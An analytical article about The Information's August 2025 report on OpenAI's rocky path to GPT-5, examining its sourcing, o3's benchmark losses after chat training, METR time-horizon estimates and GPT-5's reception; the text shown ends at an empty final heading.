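# The Information's August 2025 report on OpenAI's path to GPT-5

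## What did the report say, and who were its sources?

"Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5" is a news article about the difficulties OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had in developing its GPT-5 model. Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati wrote it for The Information, a subscription news site that covers the technology industry. It came out around 1 August 2025, about a week before OpenAI released GPT-5. Its public page shows no date, but Platformer described it as an article from the previous week in *GPT-5 is alive*, published on launch day, 7 August.

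Other outlets focused on two of its claims. One was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The other was that o3, an OpenAI model with very strong published test results, had lost most of its gains when the company turned it into a chat product. The reporters concluded from these and other problems that AI progress was slowing across the industry.

Readers without a subscription see only the headline, a two-sentence summary and three short paragraphs. The rest reached the public through outlets that quoted or paraphrased the article and sometimes mixed in their own material.

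### The models and how OpenAI trains them

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023, 34 months later, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Between the two, in late 2022, it launched ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a version tuned for conversation. GPT-4 was a large and obvious improvement. Reuters' *OpenAI's long-awaited GPT-5 model nears release* (2025) notes that GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth on a simulated bar exam and GPT-4 in the top tenth. After that, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI releases GPT-5*, people used "GPT-5" as shorthand for whatever the next generation of AI would be able to do. OpenAI could have given the name to any model, but customers and investors would have expected another jump of the same kind.

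The first and usually largest stage of training such a model is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge but doesn't teach it to respond as an assistant. It may follow a question with three more questions, as a web page might. All later training is called post-training. One part teaches the model to follow instructions and converse, which produces the chat version that ChatGPT customers use. In another part, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the answers that scored well.

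In 2024 OpenAI added a second line of products, reasoning models, alongside the GPT series. It trained these models, o1 and then o3, largely by RL to work through a problem at length before answering. They rely on test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering rather than during training, so a developer can get better results on a hard problem by letting the model work longer, without training a new one. In December 2024 OpenAI published test results for o3-preview, a version of o3 that it never released. Customers received a different version of o3 in April 2025. GPT-5 was supposed to bring the two lines together. Reuters noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier in 2025 that GPT-5 would combine the company's large models with test-time compute.

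### The claims and the people behind them

The claim about a smaller leap does not appear in the free part of the article. Creative Collaboration's *Open AI's GPT-5* (2025), a repost of a piece from the news site Mashable, quotes the claim that the improvements "won't be comparable to the leaps in performance of earlier GPT-branded models". The Mashable writer credited several sources inside OpenAI and Microsoft, its partner and investor. Techmeme, which collects technology headlines, introduced the same claim with the singular "Source". The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, the fullest summary, attributes the claim to The Information without mentioning a person behind it. So the article's best-known claim may come from one source or several.

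The reporters certainly made it, though. After the launch, Palazzolo wrote in a newsletter for The Information that its readers already knew the jump from GPT-4 would be less impressive than earlier ones, "thanks to our deep dive".

According to The Decoder, the article also reported that internal tests of GPT-5 showed progress in programming, mathematics and following complex instructions, such as those for automating a customer service workflow. People familiar with the evaluations said that GPT-5 built more user-friendly applications and managed its computing power better, using more for hard requests and less for easy ones. It was reportedly more capable than GPT-4o, OpenAI's main chat model since 2024, without using much more compute. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5*, a commentary from the days before the launch, repeats much the same list from the article.

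The attribution is clearest for o3, because the main passage about it is in the article's free opening. Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati recalled the excitement over the December results, then wrote that when OpenAI's researchers made a chat version that could respond to customers' instructions, the published gains "largely vanished, according to two people involved in its development". The Decoder, citing the paywalled part, reports that one source told The Information that OpenAI had to "dumb down" the model, and that this hurt it both in ChatGPT and in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder, the model had to be dumbed down because it had not had enough training in real conversation.

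The article then covered Orion, OpenAI's internal name for a large model that the company had hoped to call GPT-5. It fell short, and OpenAI released it in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. According to The Decoder, which cites The Information, Orion fell short because changes to pretraining that worked on small models stopped working as the models grew, and because good web text was running out. The Information had already reported Orion's weakness in November 2024, citing anonymous employees who saw a "far smaller" gain from it than GPT-4 had brought, according to Digital Trends' *Is AI already plateauing?*

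The Information also reported that as late as June 2025, no model in development at OpenAI seemed good enough to be called GPT-5. The Decoder attributes this to "sources" and Mashable to "insiders", but Platformer quotes the original sentence, which cites "a person who has worked on it". Second-hand accounts turned one source into several within a few days, which is a reason to distrust their other plurals, including Mashable's "multiple sources" for the claim about a smaller leap.

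The report's broadest claim, that OpenAI's troubles "point to slowing AI progress across the industry", has no visible source. It appears in the summary under the headline and is the journalists' own inference. The summary also mentions researchers who expect advances in reinforcement learning to help overcome the slowdown, but gives neither their names nor their number. One company's problems with one product are weak evidence about an entire industry. The paywalled text may contain evidence about other companies, but none of the outlets that relayed the report attributed any to The Information.

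The Decoder does offer such evidence, but apparently on its own account, since it attributes none of it to The Information. The evidence should therefore not count as part of what the reporters found. The Decoder says Anthropic's Claude 4 models had also brought only modest improvements outside coding. It lists well-known people who had predicted a plateau, including Bill Gates, the critic Gary Marcus, OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Meta's Yann LeCun. It also compares the two versions of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and describes how o3-pro, a costlier variant, reportedly took several minutes and $80 of computing to answer "Hi, I'm Sam Altman".

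The source of some other claims in The Decoder's piece is less clear. The piece describes a breakthrough in late 2023 with a model called Q*, which solved mathematics problems it had not seen before. It also describes OpenAI's training of o3, in which a "teacher model" with much more compute than o1 and access to the web and code answered expert-level questions and improved by comparing its answers with human solutions. Finally, it mentions a "universal verifier", which scores answers even in subjective fields such as creative writing. The Algorithmic Bridge attributes the claim about the verifier to The Information, so that claim very likely comes from the article. The other details read like insider reporting, but The Decoder does not name their source.

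### How much the sourcing can bear

The claim about o3 comes from two people who helped develop it, and they are about as good as sources get. They could have seen both versions take the same tests, while most outsiders could try only the version that OpenAI released. But the free text doesn't include a figure for how much performance was lost. A "gain" is a difference from an earlier model, so it can disappear even if the score falls only a little. Suppose o1 scored 70 on some test, o3-preview 85 and the chat version 73. Four fifths of the gain would be gone, but customers would still have a slightly better model than before. The two developers may have meant a loss like that or a much deeper one, and the three models' scores on a named test would have shown which.

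The June claim is different because OpenAI's management decides whether a model deserves the name GPT-5, and someone who worked on the model would know their own team's mood better than management's deliberations. Still, the claim is specific and has a date. It is also compatible with a good GPT-5 in August, since two months of further post-training can change a model a lot.

The smaller leap is the hardest of these claims for even a senior insider to judge. It compares two intervals of more than two years each, and a test that separated GPT-3 from GPT-4 is often too easy to separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, thinks no single objective measure of long-term progress exists. Its own comparison used benchmarks that were prominent in each period and found dramatic gains for both generations. Without a list of tests, "smaller" is an impression, which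 may be accurate but depends on which models the source had used recently. Someone who had worked with o3 since the spring would see less novelty in GPT-5 than someone coming straight from the GPT-4 of 2023.

OpenAI's leaders made this argument after the model was released. In *Sam Altman says the GPT-5 haters got it all wrong* (2025), an interview article from October, Altman contradicted the claim on the record. He said GPT-5's advance over GPT-4 was "bigger than the jump from 3 to 4", but that the company had released "a lot of stuff along the way". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed that people were underwhelmed because the company had been "showing our hand". Altman had an obvious interest in saying so, and in the article he gives no more figures than the anonymous sources did. But he is right that the size of the advance depends on which earlier model GPT-5 is compared with.

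Nobody outside The Information knows who the sources were, so we can only guess at their motives. A researcher whose project had failed might want to blame another team's methods. If some of the sources worked at Microsoft, as Mashable reports, their employer was a partner then quarrelling with OpenAI (The Algorithmic Bridge calls the relationship a "perpetual feud"). A loyal employee might have wanted to lower expectations before the launch. But most of the staff had a financial reason not to leak a story about failed models. Platformer's launch-day column lists a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was in early talks about a share sale for current and former employees, at a valuation of $500 billion. If the sources held shares, they are somewhat more believable, because they had little to gain financially from the story.

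Reuters published the closest thing to a second opinion on 6 August. Two early testers, both bound by non-disclosure agreements, told the agency that GPT-5 had impressed them at coding and at solving science and mathematics problems, but that the leap from GPT-4 was not as large as the one before. Their account closely matches The Information's article, but it is weaker corroboration because both groups of sources are anonymous and nobody can check whether they overlap. Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 could be OpenAI's most powerful model yet* relayed another pre-launch report by The Information, which relied on a single tester who called the model a significant step forward. The two verdicts gave readers very different expectations, although they are compatible, since a step can be significant and still smaller than the last one.

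After the launch, a named source publicly supplied some of the evidence the article had lacked. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes Rohan Pandey, who worked on GPT-5 at OpenAI, as saying that each earlier generation since GPT-2 had used roughly a hundred times the pretraining compute of the one before, but that GPT-5 had not. His statement gives a reason why people inside the company might have expected a smaller improvement, though it does not measure that improvement. Other researchers can test his statement against their own estimates.

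OpenAI declined to comment to Reuters, and neither the free part of The Information's article nor any of the outlets that relayed it quotes a reply from the company. Its first public answer was, in effect, the launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), which called the model "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models". A year later, according to *OpenAI 的中场战事* (2026) from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, Altman admitted that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in pretraining research. He was speaking in an interview for TIME's cover article, Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). In 爱范儿's account, Altman mentions neither Orion nor a year, but he is discussing the same stage of training that The Information's sources had complained about.

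## Did o3 lose ability when it became a chat model?

Released o3 scored far below o3-preview on the two tests that outside evaluators ran, but only slightly below it on OpenAI's own science and coding tests. Chat training was also only one of several changes OpenAI made between the two versions. So the evidence only partly supports the two developers' statement to The Information that the published gains "largely vanished" in the chat version.

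### Visual puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, tried o3-preview on 100 private puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. GPT-4o had scored 5%. The runs with 1,024 attempts used about 172 times as much compute, and ARC Prize estimates that they cost $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the runs with 6.

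The released o3 did much worse on the same set, scoring 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). In the December tests, "low" meant fewer attempts, while in the April tests it meant a setting that makes the model think for less time, so the 76% and 41% scores don't compare the two models at the same compute.

The high-effort results don't help much, because released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles at that setting. It got 82% of those right, close to the December scores, but the 37 were probably easier than average, since the answers that came back first were more often correct. ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard. At medium effort, seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize marked them wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been only 60%.

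"Largely vanished" is a fair description of the result on this test. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 scored about 20 percent above o1. If that means percentage points, o1 scored about 33%, o3-preview gained between 43 and 55 points over o1, and the released o3 kept between a third and a half of that gain.

Chat training may not be the reason for the loss of ability. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from o3-preview, fine-tuned for chat and product use. It also handled images, which o3-preview did not, and customers could not buy as much test-time compute as o3-preview had used.

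The two models also differed in how much they had been trained on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. In December, ARC Prize wrote that o3-preview's training had included 75% of the public training set, which would be about 300 of the 400 puzzles in that set. In April it wrote 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could mean 600 or more, since 800 puzzles have been published. I prefer the December wording because it is more specific. OpenAI did not train released o3 directly on any of the puzzles, though its training data may have included some of them from the web. When ARC Prize published the December scores, it had not tested a version of o3-preview without the puzzle training, so it could not tell how many points that training had added.

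The Decoder adds that released o3 was "an overall smaller model", a claim that isn't in ARC Prize's analysis. The Decoder may have misread a post on X in which ARC Prize wrote that all the released "compute tiers" were smaller than the version it had tested. A TechCrunch report reprinted by Business Ghana quotes that post, which is about how much computing the model does per answer, not the size of the model.

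### Hard mathematics

FrontierMath is a collection of new, unpublished mathematics problems. GPT-4 and Google's Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI announced in December that o3 had solved just over 25%. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that on 18 April Epoch AI, which created the test, published a score of about 10% for the released version of o3.

This comparison is weaker than the one on ARC-AGI-1 because OpenAI ran the December test itself. Epoch AI suggested that the gap might exist because OpenAI used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work), more test-time compute, or different problems, since the set had grown from 180 to 290. According to the report that Business Ghana reprinted, OpenAI's December results also included a lower-bound score, which matched Epoch AI's measurement. So under less generous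 conditions, o3-preview may have done no better than the released o3.

A change of setup can produce a gap this large. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two scores for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. OpenAI reported over 32% when it prompted the model to use Python, and Epoch AI measured 11% with its own scaffold. In Epoch AI's April test, o3 also scored below o4-mini, a small model that OpenAI released for ChatGPT on the same day. That would be odd if turning a model into a chat product generally destroyed its mathematical ability.

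OpenAI's role in FrontierMath also raised the suspicion that it had trained on the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the problems and has the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Access alone doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but it is a reason to give Epoch AI's figure more weight than OpenAI's.

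### Science and coding

If chat training had damaged o3's reasoning in general, its scores should have fallen on other hard tests too. Several scores that the vendor CometAPI lists for the April release appear to be the December ones, since they include the 87.5% on ARC-AGI that only o3-preview achieved. Beebom, a technology site, gives figures for the released o3. For programming contests, OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives the rating of an early o3 checkpoint, a copy saved during development. *OpenAI releases o3, a model that tops 99% of human competitors* (Buntz, 2025) gives a rough standing for the released model.

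| Test | o3-preview or early checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 96.7% on the 2024 exam | 98.4% on the 2025 exam, using Python |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | Rating of 2724, 99.8th percentile | Ahead of 99% of human competitors |

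Only the first two rows allow a direct comparison. OpenAI (2025) warned in its release post against comparing AIME scores obtained with Python to scores obtained without it. The released model's Codeforces standing is too imprecise to show a small loss.

Released o3 kept most of the early version's gain over o1 on SWE-bench Verified. In OpenAI's paper, the early o3 scored 22.8 points above o1, so o1 must have scored about 49%. Released o3 was still about 20 points ahead of o1, almost nine tenths of the original gain. The April test left out 23 of the 500 tasks because they would not run on OpenAI's systems. Even if released o3 had failed all of them, it would have scored about 66% and kept three quarters of the gain.

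The loss on GPQA Diamond was somewhat larger. The released o3 got 16.7% of the questions wrong, about a third more than o3-preview, which got 12.3% wrong. That is a real decline, though a customer would hardly notice it. OpenAI reported that outside experts found 20% fewer major errors in o3's work than in o1's on difficult real-world tasks.

None of this seems to fit the claim that the gains "largely vanished", but the developers may still have been right about what they saw. OpenAI ran its April tests at high reasoning effort, and many customers probably used less. The developers could also have been describing an early chat version that OpenAI improved before release, although The Information's wording doesn't suggest that.

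### What could explain the drop

Released o3 lost only a little on SWE-bench Verified, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that conversational training displaced its reasoning skill. If that had happened, the model should have done worse on every kind of hard problem, even with plenty of time to think. The damage may still have been limited to unfamiliar problems such as the ARC puzzles.

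A smaller model would also do worse on nearly every test, and probably worst on those that need a lot of knowledge. The GPQA Diamond score fell two points more than the SWE-bench Verified score, but that difference is too small to support a conclusion. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had changed the model to make it "more cost efficient" and more useful in general, according to Candid.Technology. That could mean a smaller model, less thinking, or both.

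Less thinking time fits the pattern better. If it caused the drops, they should be largest on tests where the December runs had used enormous amounts of compute, and scores should recover when the model thinks for longer. Released o3 gained 12 points on ARC-AGI-1 between low and medium effort. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect for released o3 on ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles of the same type. Its score rose from 68% at low effort to 77% at medium, compared with 73% for people, so it had hardly lost the ability to solve these puzzles.

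The remaining possible explanation is that o3-preview had practised on the benchmark, in which case the released model's score should drop only on ARC-AGI-1. Beger and colleagues have indirect evidence that such practice affects scores. Testers normally give models the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. They replaced the digits with symbols such as "!" and "?", which leaves the puzzles logically unchanged, and gave them to GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model. Its score on ARC-AGI-1 fell by about 14 points in both runs, from 77% to 63% in one and from 81% to 67% in the other. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the usual format through training on ARC tasks. The experiment was preliminary and tested a different model, but if practice added 14 points to o3-preview's score, it would account for more than half of the gap between that model's 76% and the released o3's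 53%.

Differences in thinking time and practice could together explain the whole drop on ARC-AGI-1. Chat training could also have done some damage, but the public scores can't separate the causes. The Decoder went too far when it took the puzzle results as a sign that the model had lost many of its reasoning abilities in the move to chat.

### Evidence from other models

A proper test would compare one model before and after the extra training and change nothing else. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a definition for the related case of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. If *J*(θ₀) is the model's reasoning performance before that training and *J*(θ) its performance afterwards, the change is

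Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀).

When Δ is negative, the loss is called a "safety tax". The same subtraction could measure the effect of chat training, but not with OpenAI's published figures for o3, because the two versions differed in many other ways.

The Chinese company Alibaba has come closer with its Qwen3 models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how researchers first taught the models to reason at length, using worked solutions and then RL on problems with checkable answers. The RL stage raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024 from 70.1 to 85.1. The team then added quick conversational replies through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. To try to preserve the reasoning skill, they had the reasoning model write some of these examples itself. A final round of RL covered more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions. Scores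 on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, still fell over these last two stages, which the team accepted in exchange for a more versatile model. So the effect that The Information's sources described has occurred in at least one well-documented family of models.

This loss isn't inevitable, though. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, trained a model called R1-Zero by RL alone. It reasoned well but wrote poorly and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company then built R1, a version fit for users, by adding conversational examples, more RL, a round of general fine-tuning and training for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives AIME 2024 scores of 71.0% for R1-Zero and 79.8% for R1, and notes that training the model to stick to one language reduced performance somewhat. R1 also had extra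 reasoning training, so its higher score doesn't show that the conversational training did no harm, but it does show that a developer can make a reasoning model usable and end up with a better one.

Research on safety training suggests that its effect on reasoning depends heavily on the training method. In *Safety Tax* (2025), safety training restored safeguards that reasoning training had weakened, but it lowered the models' reasoning ability. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found the same harm from supervised fine-tuning, while RL improved both safety and reasoning. The paper left larger models to future work. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes other remedies, such as freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. Teaching a model to refuse differs from teaching it to chat, but in both cases later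 training can overwrite what the model learned earlier.

I therefore think chat training likely reduced o3's ability somewhat, but is unlikely to have caused most of the drop on ARC-AGI-1 or FrontierMath.

### How GPT-5 dealt with the problem

GPT-5 combined OpenAI's reasoning models and its GPT series in one product but kept them as separate models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model called gpt-5-main, which answers most questions, and a reasoning model called gpt-5-thinking for harder ones. OpenAI presented them as the successors to GPT-4o and o3 respectively. A router chooses between them based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the request, the need for tools and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on data such as when users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether the answers are correct.

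With this arrangement, OpenAI did not need one set of parameters to be good at both quick conversation and long reasoning. But some of the conflict remained, because customers also talk to gpt-5-thinking, which needs its own conversational and safety training. OpenAI said it planned to combine the abilities in a single model "in the near future".

Alibaba moved in the opposite direction, first putting both modes into Qwen3 and later releasing separate thinking and instruction-following versions. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares the combined and separate versions at one model size. On AIME 2025, the separate thinking version scored 85.0, against 70.9 for the combined model in thinking mode. The instruction-following version improved even more, from 21.6 to 61.3, so much of the gain probably came from better training overall rather than from the separation.

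## Did GPT-5 turn out as the report had led readers to expect?

OpenAI released GPT-5 to free users and most paying ones on 7 August 2025. Its executives had teased the model on social media during the preceding week. The Information's Palazzolo wrote that the hour-long launch event reminded her of the flashiest iPhone launches. OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT, replacing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5.

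The launch went badly. In one bar chart in the livestream, the bar for a score of 52.8% was taller than the bar for o3's 69.1%. The router, which chooses between the fast model and the reasoning model, broke down for part of the first day, so GPT-5 seemed less capable than it was. Many customers also found that the model they were used to was gone.

Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes the reaction to GPT-5 as the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history. Within a week the company had restored older models and raised paying customers' limits on the reasoning models. Altman told reporters over dinner that week, "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout." He said OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade and had not considered how attached some people were to GPT-4o.

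### Complaints about the product

Much of the anger had little to do with GPT-5's ability. Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch* that users objected to the model's colder persona. Some of that coldness was probably deliberate. OpenAI had trained the model to flatter people less, and on the company's own tests the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. In its launch post, OpenAI warned that such changes can reduce user satisfaction. About an hour before the dinner, according to an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, OpenAI changed GPT-5 to bring back some of GPT-4o's "warmth".

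Other complaints were about the model's ability. Gizmodo's *As People Ridicule GPT-5, Sam Altman Says OpenAI Will Need ‘Trillions’* reports that many users called GPT-5 dumb and worse than its predecessor. Some of them may have tried it while the router was down. Free users also had to wait up to a few days for full reasoning, and until then many were judging only the fast model.

Developers, who use the models through the API and so don't depend on ChatGPT's router, were more enthusiastic. Altman said API traffic had doubled within 48 hours (Platformer, in its account of the dinner, reported that revenue had doubled instead). Both figures come from OpenAI, and new models attract people who want to try them.

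### The forecasts, one at a time

The forecast about coding was right. In her newsletter after the launch, Palazzolo wrote that GPT-5 had improved "as we predicted" at practical programming and at designing websites and apps. She was judging her own outlet's forecast, but other evidence supports it. OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 69.1% for the released o3 on the same number of tasks. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly superior to OpenAI's earlier models at coding. Geek News Central's *Sam Altman Says Open AI “Totally Screwed Up Some Things”* (2025), which relays a CNBC report, says that the startups Cursor, Vercel and Factory had made GPT-5 the default in certain products within a week. Cursor is not neutral, since its chief executive helped demonstrate GPT-5 at the launch, but a company that sells coding tools has a good reason not to give its customers a bad default.

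Palazzolo also listed creative writing among the improvements The Information had predicted. The Decoder's summary of the article contains no such forecast.

GPT-5 also improved at mathematics, though it is hard to say by how much. It scored 94.6% on AIME 2025 without tools, so close to the maximum that the exam could not have measured a large gain.

OpenAI reported significant gains on complex instructions, and developers told The Information that GPT-5 was better at digesting long prompts. OpenAI's scores need some care, however. It found that GPT-4o, the standard grader for the MultiChallenge test, often misjudged answers, so it used o3-mini instead. This may well have made the grading more accurate, but it also means that OpenAI picked one of its own models to grade another.

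The Information's sources were half right that GPT-5 would manage its computing power better. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 with thinking outperformed o3 while producing 50–80% fewer output tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), so it was more efficient once it had started to reason. But identifying which problems needed more reasoning had been one of its main selling points, and several developers told Palazzolo that it often failed to do this. If they used ChatGPT on the first day, the broken router may explain some of these failures.

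The sources had also said that GPT-5 would be more capable than GPT-4o without using much more compute. OpenAI did not publish how much compute either model uses per answer, so outsiders can't check the claim. Platformer found GPT-5 notably faster in many cases, which is at least consistent with it.

The Decoder's summary omits a large improvement in reliability. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI also found that, on typical ChatGPT prompts with web search enabled, GPT-5's answers when using reasoning were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. For people who rely on the answers, this improvement could matter more than a few points on a coding test.

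### Was it a smaller leap?

The report's best-known forecast was that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. This is hard to test because few benchmarks work for all three models. Epoch AI notes that before GPT-5's release, o3 had already scored 93% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, and o4-mini had scored 99% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

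The dramatic gains that Epoch AI found for both generations therefore come from different tests, which it chose partly because the older model struggled with them. Such tests tend to show large gains, so the finding is weak evidence of which leap was larger. Epoch AI also counted raw percentage points, although a rise from 90% to 95% may be harder than one from 50% to 55%. However, Epoch AI had no score for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on three of the tests and used a later, probably better version, which makes GPT-5's gain look smaller than it was.

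A measure called the time horizon does cover all three models. It comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Kwa and colleagues (2025) define it as the time that people typically take over tasks which a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results:

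*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and β sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which *p* is one half. METR first put GPT-5's time horizon at 138 minutes, but the model's success varied widely among tasks of about that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

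From these first estimates, Epoch AI calculated that the time horizon grew 36-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second increase was smaller but took less time, about 29 months instead of 34. Dividing each period by its number of doublings gives the pace. METR has since revised some of the estimates, and the table shows both versions.

| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
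|---|---|---|
| First estimates | 36-fold: 5.2 doublings, one every 6.6 months | 25-fold: 4.6 doublings, one every 6.2 months |
| After the January 2026 revision | 23-fold: 4.5 doublings, one every 7.5 months | 61-fold: 5.9 doublings, one every 4.9 months |

METR's first estimates support The Information's account of the size of the leap but show no slowdown. Its revised estimates reverse which leap between models was larger. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or longer. In the revised estimates, GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, and GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

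METR did not re-estimate GPT-3, so the 23-fold figure compares an old estimate for GPT-3 with a new one for GPT-4. The first estimates imply a horizon of about 9 seconds for GPT-3. That horizon would have to fall by more than 60%, to below 3.5 seconds, for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to remain the larger of the two. The estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 that METR reassessed fell by 35% and 57%.

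METR (2026) made a second change in March, correcting a statistical mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. Even if GPT-5's horizon were 20% shorter and GPT-4's 20% longer, GPT-5's would still be about 41 times GPT-4's.

So far the revised figures count against the "smaller leap", but comparing them by doublings assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. GPT-5's rise from 3.5 minutes to 214 includes most of that range. If the range is excluded, GPT-4 gained about 3.7 doublings on GPT-3, and GPT-5 gained about 2.8 on GPT-4. GPT-5's leap is then the smaller one again, but the pace was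 nearly the same in both intervals, at one doubling outside the range every nine or ten months. This calculation is rough because it combines Fithian's curve with METR's own horizons.

Which of the two leaps was larger therefore depends on choices that reasonable people make differently, and each estimate is very uncertain. METR's revised range for GPT-5 runs from 117 to 480 minutes. The estimated pace of improvement is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The Information's sources may have been right that the leap was smaller, but on this measure progress did not slow down.

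### Two readings of the reception

The case for being disappointed in GPT-5 is stronger than the anger about GPT-4o makes it look. On GPQA Diamond, the most expensive version of GPT-5 scored 88.4%, less than a point above the result OpenAI had published for o3-preview in December 2024. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 beat o3-preview by about three points. GPQA scores had little room left to rise by then, but anyone who had taken the December results as a preview of the next product had already seen most of these gains. In August they got a model they could use, with roughly the performance they had seen in December.

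Some people who follow AI progress closely had also thought more was possible. Two weeks after the launch, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was less than a third of that. Greenblatt concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than its historical rate, but without any very large jumps. His assessment is more useful than the critic Gary Marcus's "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" because he specified how much progress would have been enough.

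The opposite reading is that GPT-5 was a strong model held to the wrong standard. The newsletter Understanding AI argued that disappointment was inevitable after GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each changed so much, and that OpenAI should probably have used the name GPT-5 for o1, its first reasoning model. The newsletter's writer found GPT-5 the most capable model he had used, though not the breakthrough its name suggested.

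On METR's revised estimates, most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had already come with the reasoning model o3. The released o3 had a horizon of 121 minutes and accounted for 5.1 of the 5.9 doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 added the other 0.8. A paying customer who had used o3 since April therefore saw only about a seventh of the progress since March 2023 when GPT-5 came out. Someone who had used only GPT-4o, with a horizon of about five minutes, stood to gain far more, but only when the router sent their question to the reasoning model.

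Altman relied on the same argument in Wired in October, when he told his critics that GPT-5's jump was the bigger of the two. METR's published estimates contradicted him at the time, but its revised estimates supported him three months later.

The second reading is the better guide to how fast AI was improving, because it includes all the progress since GPT-4, but it doesn't excuse the marketing. Understanding AI wrote that OpenAI had done nothing in particular to hype the model, which is hard to reconcile with the week of teasing that Palazzolo described. OpenAI called GPT-5 a significant leap over *all* its previous models. That invited a comparison with o3, the one in which GPT-5 looked least impressive.

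### Did the report shape the reception?

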